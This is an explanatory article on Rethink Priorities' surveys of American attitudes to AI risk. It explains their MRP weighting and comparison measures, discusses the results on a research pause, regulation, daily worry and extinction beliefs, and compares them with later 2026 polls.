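# David Moss and Rethink Priorities' surveys of public attitudes to AI risk

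## Who is David Moss, and how do the surveys turn online answers into national estimates?

David Moss is the Principal Research Director of Rethink Priorities, a research organisation with roots in effective altruism, and oversees its survey work. Since 2023 Moss, the psychologist Jamie Elsey and colleagues have polled thousands of US adults about artificial intelligence, asking how much they worry about it, whether they would support regulation or a pause in research, and how likely they think AI is to cause human extinction. The respondents are paid volunteers from online panels, and there is no reason to expect them to resemble the country. A statistical model turns their answers into national percentages, and the accuracy of those percentages depends on which differences between the respondents and the country the model can correct.

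Effective altruism (EA) is a philosophy and a community that use evidence and reasoning to find the most effective ways of doing good. Its members mostly favour work on global poverty, factory farming and risks to the long-term future, including AI. Marcus A. Davis and Peter Wildeford founded Rethink Priorities in 2018 to help funders and charities choose among these kinds of problems. Surveys are a small part of its work. Rethink Priorities estimated its survey department's 2025 spending at about $355,000, out of $5.75 million for the whole organisation.

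Moss studied philosophy at Cambridge and does academic research in moral psychology, the study of how people make moral judgements. An older Rethink Priorities staff biography also lists a job at Charity Science, a nonprofit in the same movement, and several years of work on the EA Survey. Moss still oversees the surveys but now focuses mainly on cross-cause prioritisation, which means comparing what a donation could achieve in fields as different as global health, animal welfare and catastrophic risk. In May 2026 Rethink Priorities launched a fund that draws on this research to split donors' money across those three fields.

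Most of the survey team's work is privately commissioned by core EA organisations and by longtermist ones, which treat positively influencing the long-term future as a key moral priority. Rethink Priorities paid for the first of its public AI polls itself. Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker with close links to EA, funded the first round of Pulse, the team's big repeated survey, and funders and charities can request questions for it. AI Impacts, a research group that has compared polls on AI, cautioned that Rethink Priorities and some other pollsters "may have agendas too". That caution seems fair, since many people in EA regard AI as one of the gravest risks. It isn't evidence that any particular number is wrong, and the team publishes enough about its methods for outsiders to look for errors.

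Elsey, who has a PhD in clinical psychology from the University of Amsterdam, did most of the analysis for the US polls. For the April 2023 poll, Elsey, Moss and Will McAuliffe developed the questions, Elsey analysed the data, and he and Moss wrote the report. By the second round of Pulse, in 2025, Elsey did both the analysis and the writing, and Moss edited and reviewed the work. Willem Sleegers, a behavioural scientist formerly of the social psychology department at Tilburg University, has worked on other surveys by the team.

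The EA Survey, the team's oldest programme, is a recurring survey of people involved in effective altruism. It dates back to the mid-2010s, before Rethink Priorities existed. The awareness surveys measure how many people outside the movement have heard of it; the first, in 2021, covered only US students, and a second in April 2022 covered the general public. The two AI polls followed in April and June 2023. Pulse, a survey of US adults about giving, cause areas, EA and AI, began in 2024 and ran again in early 2025. The team also runs framing tests, experiments that compare people's reactions to different names or descriptions of the same idea.

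### From paid volunteers to a national percentage

Pollsters divide samples into two kinds. In a probability sample, as AAPOR (the American Association for Public Opinion Research) defines it, the pollster selects people from a known list, and everyone on the list has a known, nonzero chance of being selected. Pew Research Center's *2025 NPORS Methodology Statement* (2025) describes a good example. Pew drew home addresses from a postal file and let people choose how to reply. Of 5,022 respondents, 2,331 filled in a paper form and 342 answered by phone. Rethink Priorities' US polls use the other kind, a non-probability or opt-in sample, in which people sign themselves up.

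The two differ less than they seem to, because most people whom a pollster selects at random don't take part. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2025) reports a cumulative response rate of 3% for the center's standing panel of randomly selected adults. Random selection still has advantages, because Pew knows whom it invited and can use paper forms to reach people who never go online.

For *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, Elsey and Moss (2023) recruited respondents through Prolific, an online pool of paid volunteers. Prolific members saw only the description "A survey about current attitudes", so nobody could choose the poll out of an interest in AI. It took about five minutes and paid £0.75. Elsey and Moss set no quotas for age, sex or anything else. They used two attention checks, one at the start and one towards the end, to exclude people who weren't reading the questions. The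 analysis included 2,444 of the 2,523 respondents. The June poll also used Prolific and had a final sample of 2,407.

The next step is multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP), which models answers by demographic group and then weights the groups by their real share of the population. It needs a model because the poll has too few respondents to average the answers in each cell. A cell is one combination of traits, such as women aged 35 to 44 in Ohio with a degree. Fifty states and the District of Columbia, two sexes, five age brackets and five levels of education make 2,550 cells, more than the number of people in the poll, even before adding race, income or party. Most cells would hold one respondent or none, and one person's answer is a poor estimate for a whole cell.

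The multilevel regression estimates how each trait is associated with the answer across the whole sample, then uses this to predict an answer for every cell, including the empty ones. It is called "multilevel" because of how it handles groups such as states. A state's estimate stays close to its respondents' answers if there are many of them, but if there are only six, the regression pulls the estimate towards what the rest of the data would predict for a similar state. Elsey and Moss used age, sex, race, household income, education, party, region and state, plus the state's Republican vote share in 2020, which helps the regression estimate answers in states with hardly any respondents. They also let the effect of education vary with age, and the effect of sex vary with race.

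Poststratification then adds the cells up in their true proportions:

$$\hat{\theta} = \sum_j \frac{N_j}{N}\,\hat{y}_j$$

Here $\hat{y}_j$ is the predicted answer in cell $j$, $N_j$ is the number of US adults in that cell, and $N$ is the total number of US adults. The population estimate is the sum of each cell's predicted answer multiplied by that cell's share of US adults.

An invented example with only two cells shows the effect. Suppose 600 graduates and 400 non-graduates answer a poll about a policy, and 45% of the graduates and 60% of the non-graduates support it. That makes 270 plus 240 supporters, or 51% of the 1,000 respondents. If only 35% of adults are graduates, the population estimate is 0.35 × 45% + 0.65 × 60% = 54.75%. The figure changed because the sample had too many graduates *and* graduates answered differently. If support had been 50% in both groups, the surplus of graduates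 would not have affected the result.

For the real polls, the cell sizes came from the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, which doesn't record party. Elsey and Moss used a second regression, on data from the 2020 Cooperative Election Study, to estimate how each demographic cell divides between the parties. The party weights are therefore estimates themselves. The calculation is Bayesian, so each result is a range of plausible values, and the team publishes a mean and a 95% interval for each one rather than a single margin of error for the whole poll.

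Elsey and Moss defend the approach by citing a 2015 paper by Wei Wang, David Rothschild, Sharad Goel and Andrew Gelman, who used MRP to forecast the 2012 US presidential election from polls of Xbox users. That sample was overwhelmingly young and male, but the adjusted estimates still did well. It's a strong precedent, but demographics and party predict attitudes to AI much less well than party and past vote predict a presidential vote, which they do extremely well. An election forecast can also be checked against the result, while there is no count of the whole public's attitudes to AI to check these estimates against.

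### Comparing one poll with another

To judge whether opinion has shifted between polls, or whether people rate one thing above another, the team uses a measure called the probability of superiority. It is the chance that a random answer from one set is higher than a random answer from another, with ties counted as half. In the June 2023 poll Rethink Priorities gave the formula in a footnote, which amounts to:

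$$\text{PSup} = \frac{\#(A > B) + 0.5 \times \#(A = B)}{\text{number of comparisons}}$$

A value of 0.5 means that neither set tends to be higher.

In another invented case, people can report only "high" or "low" worry, and the share who say "high" rises from 40% in the first year to 50% in the second. If one answer is drawn at random from each year, the later answer is higher in 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of draws. The two are equal in 50% of draws (20% both high, 30% both low). The probability of superiority counts each tie as half, so it is 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.55.

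The share of people reporting high worry rose by ten points. If nobody switched the other way, 10% of people changed their answer, so the result does not mean that 55% became more worried. A poll that questions different people each time can't show how many individuals changed their answers.

The wording in the June 2023 poll was nearly right. It described a 52% chance that a randomly chosen June respondent would be more worried than a randomly chosen April one, and a footnote dealt with ties. In the second-wave Pulse report on AI, Rethink Priorities found values of 0.57 and 0.59 against the two 2023 polls and wrongly took them to mean that "57%-59% of US adults would be expected to report higher worry" than in 2023. The data can't support that claim, and even as a claim about random pairs it is too high because some pairs are tied. For example, the first wave of Pulse reported 58% against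 April 2023, but the published percentages for those two polls imply that the later answer is strictly higher in only about 43% of pairs, lower in about 28%, and the same in the rest.

The mistake may be an innocent one, because Pulse also uses the measure within respondents, for instance when the same person rates both cancer research and animal welfare. There, "about 75% of adults would rate this higher" is an acceptable paraphrase as long as ties are rare, because each comparison is between one person's own ratings. It isn't acceptable for comparisons across years, which are not made within respondents.

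### What the weighting can't fix

MRP relies on the assumption that, within each cell, people who join online panels would answer the same way on average as people who don't. If the two groups differ because of something the model doesn't measure, the resulting error remains in the national estimate.

Internet use is an obvious possible source of bias in an online survey, so Elsey and Moss tested its effect. They couldn't include it in the MRP, which needs population counts for every combination of traits, but simpler weighting needs only the overall totals for each trait. They asked respondents how often they used the internet and produced a second set of estimates with weights that included the answer. The two sets differed little, if at all. Where infrequent users did differ from heavy users, they tended to be *more* concerned about AI, so an excess of heavy users would, if anything, make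 the public look less concerned than it is. The June poll included the same check, with the same result.

Online polls miss people who don't use the internet. Elsey and Moss cite Pew data from 2021 in which about 7% of US adults said they never used it. Leaving out a group that small can cause only limited error. If a poll finds 51% support among the other 93%, the true national figure would be 54% if every offline adult were a supporter and 47% if none were.

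Interest in technology is harder to dismiss. Someone who fills in surveys on a website for 75p may well be more at ease with computers than a neighbour of the same age, income, education and party, and may feel differently about AI as a result. Suppose (these numbers are invented too) that technology enthusiasts make up half of a panel but 30% of the public in every demographic cell, and that 40% of enthusiasts and 60% of everyone else support some restriction on AI. Support would then be 50% in the panel and 54% among the public. MRP would leave the estimate at 50%, since the cells are already in the right proportions. The survey's neutral title stops people from choosing this survey for its subject, but it doesn't help here because they joined the panel long before they saw it. The internet check covers only part of the worry, to the extent that enthusiasm and time online go together.

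*Pulse*, Rethink Priorities' report on the 2024 wave, warns in its methods notes that panel members may be unrepresentative in ways the survey's adjustments don't capture, and that the real uncertainty is therefore larger than the reported margins of error.

The same notes show that Pulse used a different supplier from the 2023 polls, recruiting from online panels run through CloudResearch, and that this time the team set quotas for age, sex, race, income, region, education and party. The screening was also much heavier. Of 8,034 people who started, 5,627 passed the first attention checks without dropping out, 5,207 remained after software checked for bots, duplicates and fraud, and 4,890 remained after the team removed people who repeatedly claimed to know things that don't exist or failed items that nearly everyone passes. That is a loss of 39%, against 3% on Prolific in April 2023. The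 second-wave report on AI gives the number of respondents, about 5,600, and the traits it adjusts for, but doesn't name the panel.

The switch matters little for a single percentage, since either panel could be off by a few points, but it matters more for trends. Pulse used CloudResearch and the 2023 polls used Prolific, so any comparison between them also picks up differences between the panels, and MRP removes only the demographic part of those differences. In the two-answer example above, a ten-point gap was enough to produce a value of 0.55. If CloudResearch's members were that much more anxious about AI than Prolific's, the measure would show a rise in worry even if the public hadn't changed. A gap that size would be large for two panels adjusted to the same demographics, so the switch probably doesn't explain the whole shift since 2023, but it could explain some of it. Asking both panels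 the worry question in the same week would show how much.

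## How much do Americans worry about AI, and do they support a pause and regulation?

Elsey and Moss estimated that about half of US adults in April 2023 would have supported a pause on some kinds of AI research, and that 70% wanted a federal agency to regulate AI. Yet 72% worried about AI only a little or not at all in their daily lives. These answers are compatible, because people can favour a precaution when a pollster describes it without thinking about AI often. The team found more daily worry in later surveys, and by autumn 2026 most Americans thought AI was developing too fast.

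Elsey and Moss modelled most of their questions on earlier polls by YouGov, Monmouth University and Harris-MITRE (the Harris Poll and MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government). They altered some of the wording to see whether the results would change. Their report dates the fieldwork to 14 April, but the version Rethink Priorities posted on the EA Forum gives both 14 and 21 April.

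### A pause and a regulator

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI labs to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. YouGov asked US adults about such a pause using three wordings and found 58–61% in support and 19–23% opposed. One wording mentioned that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter. Elsey and Moss suspected a demand effect, in which people give the answer a question seems to suggest. In their version, they mentioned only "some" technology leaders and briefly gave the opposing view of "other technology leaders". They estimated that 51% would support a pause and 25% would oppose it, with 20% neutral and 4% unsure.

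They suggest that the more neutral wording may explain the lower support. It probably explains some of the difference, but one of YouGov's wordings also included a short statement of opposition, and it got 60% support and 21% opposition, much like YouGov's other wordings. So mentioning the opposing view doesn't seem to reduce support much. Leaving out the number of signatories may have mattered more, and the two pollsters also used different panels. In every version, supporters outnumbered opponents by at least two to one.

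The letter asked the labs to pause voluntarily, but a YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, a group that advocates tighter control of AI, asked about a legally enforced pause. It found 49% for and 25% against, almost the same as Elsey and Moss's result. Legal enforcement may therefore not reduce support much, although nobody tested the two versions side by side.

The polls on regulation differ much more. In November 2022, 82% of the 2,050 adults in the Harris-MITRE poll supported government regulation of AI. In January 2023, Monmouth asked about a federal agency that would regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates drugs and medical devices, and found 55% in favour and 41% opposed. Elsey and Moss asked nearly the same question and estimated 70% in favour, 21% opposed and 9% unsure.

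Wording can explain why the Harris-MITRE figure is the highest. Respondents could take "regulation" to mean only privacy rules, whereas the FDA can keep a product off the market. But wording does little to explain the 15-point gap between Monmouth and Elsey and Moss. OpenAI released GPT-4 and the pause letter appeared between the two polls, so opinion may have changed. The panels may also have differed. And if Elsey and Moss's respondents answered the pause question first, as the order of the report suggests, they had just read that some technology leaders were alarmed. We can't tell from the published results how much each of these mattered. It's safer to say that a majority favoured an FDA-like regulator than to rely on the 70% figure.

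Supporters of a pause outnumbered opponents in every group Elsey and Moss examined, though men were about one and a half times as likely as women to oppose one. Women were also more supportive of regulation. Party made no clear difference to views on a pause, but Democrats favoured an FDA for AI more than Republicans and independents did. Elsey and Moss suggest this may be because people pictured companies pausing voluntarily, whereas an FDA for AI plainly means more government.

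AI Impacts cautions that pollsters such as Rethink Priorities may have agendas, which is a good reason to look closely at these choices. Elsey and Moss left out the thousand signatories and included the opposing view, though a pollster who wanted to show high support for a pause could have done the reverse. They published their wording and found less support than YouGov had. They also reported several findings that are awkward for anyone campaigning on AI risk, and warned that there may be "little mass appeal" for more extreme positions. They found more support for a regulator than Monmouth had, but slanted wording is an unlikely cause because they borrowed Monmouth's question almost unchanged. They could still have had an agenda in choosing which questions to ask, but this evidence makes it hard to argue that they inflated support for a pause.

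### More good or more harm?

In their April poll, Elsey and Moss estimated that 48% of adults expected AI to do more good than harm, 31% expected more harm than good, and 19% expected equal amounts. A few months earlier, Monmouth had found 9% expecting more good, 41% more harm and 46% equal amounts. This was the largest difference between any result in the April poll and the earlier poll it was modeled on.

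The answer options explain some of the gap. Elsey and Moss offered finer gradations of good and harm, so people who leaned slightly one way could say so instead of choosing the middle answer. But the middle answer was only 27 points lower in their poll than in Monmouth's. Even if all of that difference had gone to "more good", Monmouth's 9% would have become 36%, still short of 48%. Elsey and Moss also mention Monmouth's smaller sample of 805, but random error in a sample that size is only a few points.

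Their better suggestion is that Monmouth's description of AI as "computers that can think for themselves" may bring hostile robots to mind. Or Prolific's members may be unusually keen on technology, which the statistical adjustment wouldn't correct. If so, the poll probably also understated daily worry and support for a pause.

People were more likely to support a pause if they expected more harm from AI, worried about it more, or thought extinction within 50 years more likely. Those who expected more good were especially likely to oppose one. Elsey and Moss adjusted for demographics and answers to the other AI questions, but a single survey can't establish which attitudes lead to which. Support for the regulator was robustly associated only with expectations of good or harm.

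The belief that AI will become very powerful doesn't seem to explain much of the support for a pause. Elsey and Moss estimated that 67% of adults thought it at least moderately likely that AI would become more intelligent than people. Women and older adults doubted this more than men and younger adults did, yet women supported a pause more than men did, and the oldest adults supported it most.

### Worry in daily life

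YouGov had asked how concerned people were that AI might end the human race, and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. Elsey and Moss thought this question was ambiguous, because a respondent might say "very concerned" if extinction seemed likely, if it would be terrible, or if the thought caused them real anxiety. They instead asked how much people worried, in their daily lives, about AI's negative effects on their own life and on society. Only 28% worried at least a fair amount.

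YouGov named a danger and asked for a reaction, so its question measures concern when people are prompted. The daily-worry question is meant to measure how much AI is on people's minds when no pollster is asking. Elsey and Moss acknowledge one weakness, which is that they didn't ask how much people worry about anything else. Perhaps most people would also say they worry "only a little bit" about nuclear war.

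The team has asked the question four times, twice in 2023 and once in each wave of Pulse. The table gives the estimated percentage of US adults choosing each answer.

| Worry about AI | April 2023 | June 2023 | July–Sept 2024 | Feb–April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 27 | 24 | 19 | 19 |
| Only a little bit | 44 | 44 | 41 | 37 |
| A fair amount | 21 | 24 | 27 | 29 |
| A lot, or nearly all the time | 8 | 8 | 14 | 15 |

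The share of Americans who worry about AI at least a fair amount rose from 28% to 44% in two years. Rethink Priorities compared levels of worry between surveys using the probability of superiority, where .5 means no difference. It was .59 for early 2025 against April 2023, but only .51 for early 2025 against the first wave of Pulse. Rethink Priorities suggested that worry might be levelling off as people got used to AI. It planned to check this with a third wave later in 2025, but does not appear to have published one.

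Most of the rise came between June 2023 and summer 2024, when Rethink Priorities also changed panels. It found at most a slight increase between the two Prolific polls, so the evidence for a substantial increase depends almost entirely on comparing different panels.

Polls that kept to one panel don't show the same rise. In Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time*, the share of adults who feel more concerned than excited about AI in daily life jumped from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, then hardly moved, at 51% in 2024 and 50% in 2025. Gallup, which runs an annual survey with Bentley University, describes the two years before 2026 as a period of improving attitudes to AI. These questions differ from the one about daily worry, and someone whose overall view of AI hasn't changed may still think about it more often once it turns up at work. Daily worry may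 well have risen, but part of the increase could easily come from the change of panel.

The surveys also don't show why worry would have risen. In a comment on *Pulse 2024*, a forum post about the first wave's AI results, Moss wrote that the team hadn't directly examined the reasons. The team originally planned to run Pulse monthly, which would have let it look for a jump in worry after events such as a new model's release. After a change in funding, it planned quarterly waves instead, but the first two were about seven months apart.

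### Danger, ethics and acceleration

Pulse also asked people how far they agreed with several positions on AI. In the second wave, about 2,800 respondents answered on a scale from -3 to +3, where positive numbers mean agreement. Rethink Priorities estimated these national averages:

- Ethics, meaning concern about problems such as biased algorithms and loss of privacy: 1.4
- AI poses significant danger: 1.2
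- Ethics over speculation, meaning a focus on those same problems ahead of more speculative harms: 1.0
- Acceleration, meaning faster development to gain AI's benefits instead of focusing on its risks: -0.3

The statement about danger ranked first in the 2024 wave, when the only ethics statement contrasted ethics with speculative harms. For the second wave, the team wrote a version without the contrast and showed each version to half of the people answering these questions. The new version scored 0.4 higher than the original and ranked above the danger statement. The danger statement therefore ranked first in 2024 partly because of how the ethics statement was worded.

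The acceleration statement also includes a contrast, since agreeing with it means setting risks aside. Many people might like faster progress on medicine or cheaper software without wanting to ignore the risks. The score of -0.3 is evidence that people oppose acceleration at the expense of caution, and a plain statement about speeding up AI might score higher. Rethink Priorities summarised the danger statement in the 2024 wave as saying that AI could endanger humanity and that this called for research, oversight, regulation or even a pause. Someone who agreed with it may have wanted only more research.

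The correlation between the answers may be more informative than their ranking. In the first wave, people who wanted ethics put ahead of speculative harms also tended to agree with the statement about danger. The correlation was .49, on a scale where 1 means that two sets of answers rank people identically and 0 means no relationship. In the second wave, the danger statement was more closely correlated with the plain ethics statement than with the one that contrasted ethics with speculative harms. Advocates who focus on extinction and advocates who focus on bias and privacy have often accused each other of drawing attention away from the real problem. If the public were split in the same way, people who wanted ethics put first would tend to reject the statement about danger.

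Rethink Priorities' explanation for the positive correlation is that many people are uneasy about several AI risks at once. This fits the data better than the possibility that some people agree with almost any survey statement. People who agreed more with acceleration tended to agree less about danger (-.34) and ethics (-.18), and a general habit of agreeing would have pushed those correlations up too. On this evidence, a campaigner who talks about catastrophe has little reason to expect hostility from people who care about privacy, and vice versa.

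### Opinion in 2026

Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared surveys by Pew, Gallup, Quinnipiac University, the Annenberg Public Policy Center and Ipsos, and found more negative views of AI than positive ones in all five. In Pew's survey, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI, and 9% were more excited than concerned. Roser excluded opt-in panels, the kind that Rethink Priorities uses, because they can give badly biased results.

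The share of optimists in a poll still depends heavily on how easily people can choose a middle answer. Quinnipiac found that 55% expected AI to do more harm than good and 34% more good than harm. In Gallup's survey, which offered a middle answer, only 9% gave the positive one, the same share as in Monmouth's poll three years earlier. But even Quinnipiac's figures are far less positive than those Elsey and Moss found in 2023, which were 48% for good and 31% for harm.

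Opinion also seems to have worsened during the past year. HotHardware's *Majority Of Americans Say AI Does More Harm Than Good, Poll Finds* gives Quinnipiac's figure for the year before as 44%. According to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*, the share of Bentley-Gallup respondents expecting more harm rose from 31% to nearly four in ten. More than half of Quinnipiac's respondents used AI for research, up from 37% a year earlier, so familiarity doesn't seem to be easing people's worries as Rethink Priorities thought it might.

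Young adults have become noticeably more wary of AI. In early 2025, those aged 18 to 24 were one of the few groups in Pulse that slightly favoured acceleration. By 2026, nearly half of adults under 30 in the Bentley-Gallup survey expected AI to do more harm than good. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026) also reported rising concern among young adults in Pew's data.

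All of these questions measure prompted reactions or expectations, including one from a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll in which 73% were very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Roser takes this to mean that most Americans believe the risk exists, but the question has the same ambiguity that Elsey and Moss saw in YouGov's question. None of these figures updates the early 2025 finding that 44% worried about AI at least a fair amount in their daily lives.

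Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reported a September poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, in which 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. People who want AI to slow down may not support a pause. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports that 65% said the government had done "too little" on regulation, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans.

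Democrats and Republicans now differ more on AI than they did in Rethink Priorities' early polls. In 2023, there was no clear difference between the parties in support for a pause. In 2024, Rethink Priorities found that they rated AI risk about equally as a cause, and saw this as an opening for bipartisan policy. By early 2025, Democrats reported more daily worry than Republicans. In the 2026 AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too fast. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans call the risks very serious.

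National politics may be part of the reason. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, note that President Trump has opposed a slowdown in AI for fear of losing ground to China, while leaders of some AI companies have called for one. Bipartisan policy is still possible, though. About eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and Labow found that similar shares of Democrats and Republicans said so.

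## How do people respond to the claim that AI could cause human extinction?

In 2023, most Americans thought AI was unlikely to wipe out humanity in the next few decades, but most also agreed that preventing this should be a global priority. These views are compatible, because even a small risk of extinction can deserve a lot of effort to prevent. When researchers later tested different ways of describing the danger, people responded favorably to the term "AI safety" but found warnings about extinction less compelling than warnings about jobs or children.

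### How likely people think extinction is

In April 2023, Rethink Priorities estimated that 9% of US adults thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within 10 years, and 22% thought so within 50 years. Younger adults took the possibility more seriously than older ones.

The team also asked people to choose the most likely cause of human extinction from a list. Nuclear war came first with 42%, followed by climate change (27%), asteroid impact (9%), a pandemic (8%) and AI (4%). Democrats chose climate change far more often than Republicans did. One team member suspected that some people chose what a good person on their political side is supposed to fear, without thinking very hard about which threat was most likely.

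People could choose only one cause, so the results don't show how many would have put AI second. For example, 48 out of 100 people might rank nuclear war first, AI second and climate change third, another 48 might rank climate change first, AI second and nuclear war third, and the remaining 4 might rank AI first. Only 4% would then choose AI, even though 52 of the 100 think it more likely than nuclear war to cause extinction, and 52 think it more likely than climate change to do so.

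But AI probably wasn't such a popular second choice in 2023. YouGov had asked people to rate each threat separately, so a threat that many people ranked second would have scored high, but AI scored below asteroid impacts.

YouGov had also asked how likely AI was to cause extinction, without a time limit. In that poll, 17% said "very likely" and 27% "somewhat likely", together twice Rethink Priorities' figure for the next 50 years. Some of YouGov's respondents may have been thinking of the very distant future, as Rethink Priorities suggested. The answer options may also have mattered, because Rethink Priorities let people say that extinction was only slightly likely. Some people with that view might have chosen "somewhat likely" in YouGov's poll.

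People might also hide their real view for fear of seeming unhinged or naive. To check for this, Rethink Priorities asked respondents to guess how many other Americans thought extinction within 10 years at least moderately likely. The assumption was that people will admit that others hold an embarrassing view even if they won't admit to holding it themselves. The average guess was 18% and the median was 13%, both higher than the 9% who said they believed this themselves. The poll can't show whether people slightly understated their own fears or overestimated everyone else's.

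More people express concern in recent polls. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites an October 2025 YouGov survey for Yahoo News, in which 53% of 1,770 adults thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. YouGov's 2023 poll, which was worded slightly differently, found 44%. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that about two-thirds of respondents in a September 2026 poll saw at least a moderate risk. That figure isn't comparable to Rethink Priorities' 22%, because someone can see a moderate risk of a disaster without thinking the disaster moderately likely.

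### Belief and worry

YouGov's question about "concern" mixed a belief with a feeling, so Moss and Elsey asked about likelihood and worry separately. The April results suggest that the distinction matters. After adjusting for demographics and the other AI questions, Rethink Priorities found that daily worry was most strongly associated with expecting AI to do more harm than good, less strongly with belief in extinction within 50 years, and least strongly with belief that AI would surpass human intelligence.

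The team offered some possible reasons. Job loss is easier to picture than extinction, even for people who expect extinction. People may also feel they can do something about their own job, and so keep thinking about it. A more mundane explanation is that "more harm than good" covers every complaint about AI, so it would correlate with worry whatever the worry was about. All of these could be true, and none of them implies that people who think extinction is likely must be anxious about it.

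### The CAIS statement

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement signed by AI researchers, industry leaders and other public figures. It called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". On 2 and 3 June, Elsey and Moss (2023), in *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction*, asked Americans about it. Using answers from 2,407 adults, they estimated that 59% agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed, and that 58% supported it and 22% opposed it. They varied which question came first, and the answers were similar enough that the choice between "agree" and "support" doesn't seem to matter much.

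Someone could agree with the whole statement and still oppose a policy such as a pause in AI research, because the statement contains no proposed law, no trade-offs and no request for anyone in particular to act. Elsey and Moss point out that people may also want specific safety measures without thinking AI belongs in the same category as nuclear war. A person who puts the chance of extinction at 1% can consistently agree with the statement, since it includes no estimate of how likely extinction is.

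Elsey and Moss asked people for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The most common answer was around 1%, but they estimated a mean of 26% and a median of 15%. They also estimated that 13% of people would say exactly zero.

Ten invented answers show most of this pattern: 0, 1, 1, 1, 10, 20, 30, 50, 60 and 87. Their mean is 26, their median is 15 and the most common answer is 1. Four of the ten people think the chance is 1% or less, but a headline that gave only the mean would suggest that Americans see a one-in-four chance of extinction. The mean also depends heavily on the few highest answers. If the highest answer were 27 instead of 87, the mean would fall to 20 and the median would stay at 15.

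Even the median is high if we take it literally. Elsey and Moss cite a survey in which AI researchers' median estimate was around 5–10%, so the typical American would be more pessimistic than the typical researcher. But they doubt that people fully grasp what their probabilities imply, with good reason. In the same poll, 68% said they worried about AI only a little bit or not at all. In April, according to Rethink Priorities, 66% had called extinction "not at all likely". The June question covered a longer period, but apparently many people who would call something "not at all likely" will still give it a few percent when asked for a number.

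Adults aged 18 to 24 were the most likely to reject the statement, although most of them still supported it. This is odd because in April younger people had been more likely to think AI might cause extinction.

### Why some people disagree

In August 2023 the team asked a new sample of 1,101 people on Prolific whether they agreed with the statement, and why. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* analyses the comments of the 342 who disagreed. Lance Bush sorted the comments by theme and Moss then checked and coded them again. A comment could count towards several themes. The most common were:

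- Other priorities matter more: 36%
- AI won't cause extinction: 23.4%
- AI isn't a threat yet: 21.6%
- AI will stay under human control: 8.8%
- AI has benefits: 8.8%
- AI isn't capable of causing harm, for instance because it isn't sentient: 5.0%

These are percentages of the people who disagreed, not of the public, and the team didn't weight them to match the population. In June, 26% of Americans disagreed. If 36% of them also objected that other problems matter more, that would be about 9% of adults.

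Rethink Priorities' press release, *New surveys find that most Americans support AI regulation* (2023), misreports one of these figures. It gives 7.9% as the share who said AI isn't a threat yet, but in the full report that is the share who said both this and that other priorities mattered more. Journalists who relied on the press release would have understated how many people raised this common objection.

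The statement probably provoked many of the comments about other priorities, since it invites a comparison with pandemics and nuclear war. "It's not nuclear war bad," one person wrote. Someone who objects to the comparison may still want governments to reduce the risk from AI, and a statement without the comparison might have met less resistance. Moss suggested that such comparisons might cause a backlash, but we can't tell from these comments whether they do. The comparison might annoy some people and still convince them that the problem is large.

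Younger respondents were more likely than older ones to mention other priorities (43.3% against 27.8%), with the two groups divided at the median age of 30. Many of the comments named climate change. Although the youngest adults were more open to the idea of extinction, they disagreed most with the statement, perhaps because they thought AI was dangerous but climate change was more urgent. However, the team found the age difference while looking for patterns in a small sample, and said it should be confirmed in a larger study.

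Moss was struck by how many people treated AI's present limits as reason enough not to worry. One person complained that Siri couldn't even take dictation reliably. Arguing for early preparation might persuade these people more than arguing that AI is dangerous, because many of them accept that it could become dangerous later. The objection that AI isn't a threat yet may be less common now that AI is much more capable, but the team hasn't published a repeat of the study.

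A more basic problem with asking people for their reasons is that they may not know them. Rethink Priorities warned that the comments might be rationalisations, which people come up with after reacting to the statement for some other reason. Even a sincere reason may be one of several. Someone who says that programmers will always control AI might hear a good rebuttal and still disagree because the claim sounds like something from a film. To find out what changes people's reactions, researchers have to vary what they tell people and compare the results.

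### Testing different descriptions

Rethink Priorities ran three pilot studies, published in 2024, to get evidence on an old argument within effective altruism. The argument is about whether to present the movement's work as effective altruism, as longtermism, as reducing existential risk (the risk of extinction or a similarly permanent disaster), or as work on particular dangers such as AI.

In the first study, about 1,400 US adults rated how much they would like a movement that promoted giving resources to various causes, on a scale from 1 ("dislike a great deal") to 7 ("like a great deal"). Half saw AI risk described as making advanced AI safe "through research and regulation", while the other half saw it described as preventing threats from advanced AI that "could threaten the extinction of humanity". The team also wrote a moderate and a more controversial version for each of the other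 causes.

People generally liked the controversial versions less. The difference was large for factory farming and digital sentience (the possible consciousness of AI systems), while climate change and pandemic preparedness did equally well in both versions. Rethink Priorities did not list AI risk among the causes with a large difference or those with none, which suggests that the extinction description reduced support modestly, if at all. We can't attribute any reduction to the word "extinction", because the other description also mentioned research and regulation. The controversial description of pandemic preparedness warned of "the destruction of humanity" but did no worse than the moderate one. Rethink Priorities suggests that COVID-19 may have made such warnings sound less alarmist for pandemics than for other threats.

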